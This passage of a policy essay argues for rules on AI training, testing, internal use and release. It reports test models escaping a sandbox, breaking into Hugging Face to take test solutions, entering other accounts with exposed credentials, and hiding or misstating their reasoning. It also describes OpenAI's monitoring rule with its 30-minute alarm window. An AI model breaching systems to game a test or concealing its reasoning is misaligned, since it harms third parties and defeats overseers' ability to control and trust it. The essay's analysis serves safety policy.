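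The test environment was supposed to have no direct internet access, but the models got out. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took solutions to the test from its database. OpenAI thinks the models were single-mindedly trying to pass the test. OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity, and Hugging Face's team separately detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI later reported that the models had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services. Fortune (2026) named a second affected company, Modal Labs.

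A rule about release would not have prevented this, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype. The version in the laboratory was more dangerous than the one available to customers. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the public that month with safeguards, and in OpenAI's later tests, the safeguards it was using for customers at the time appeared strong enough to have prevented the break-in.

A capability threshold might not have helped either. OpenAI's framework can require a halt in development, but only after someone finds out that a model may be Critical. In July, running the test meant to measure the danger was itself dangerous.

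Axios reported that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models, like OpenAI's, had broken into real systems during tests.

By November, some Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted that their companies could safely release their newest models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, and whether to train new ones at all. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

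These anonymous accounts may be as unrepresentative as other leaks to reporters. But they describe a long-running disagreement about risk, which doesn't look much like go fever.

Keeping the models inside the companies would prevent misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic made a similar point in its reply to Axios:

> "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

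The company added that its responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses models itself. Staff already use unreleased models for serious work, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Outsiders have less chance to find flaws in a model they can't use. Amazon's researchers, for example, could not have reported a weakness in Fable 5 if Anthropic had not released it.

### Where a rule would have to apply

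The first rule has to take effect before training or testing gives a model tools and a possible route to other computers. It should therefore depend on a forecast of the model's abilities, with a margin for error, rather than on test results. Gan distinguishes the danger of operating a model from the danger of creating a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. A company that restricts only releases does nothing about the second danger.

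OpenAI adopted a rule of roughly this kind after the July incident. Before then, it had not monitored every test and training run in which a model could use tools. In August it required monitoring of all tests and reinforcement learning with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring system alerts staff to any likely breach of a critical security boundary that it detects. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

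This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe. The pause is also short and affects only one piece of work, so staff have little reason to explain the alarm away. But monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, so managers may later be tempted to monitor less work.

Internal use needs a separate rule because employees may give a model access to company systems or use it to help build its successor, even if the company never plans to sell the model. From 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring of all internal use of Astra with tools, not just use in tests and training.

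Release rules should be stricter when a release is harder to undo. Publishing a model's weights requires the most evidence of safety, because the company can't recall them if it later learns of a problem. A company can release a hosted model on weaker evidence if it has decided beforehand what would make it withdraw the model, and if the harm before withdrawal is likely to be small.

Each expansion of access also needs its own criterion, especially if the company removes safeguards for the new users. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, for example, it planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry filters. Before the first users get access, a company should write down which findings would lead it to cancel the next stage, because customers may already be waiting for that stage by the time it is due.
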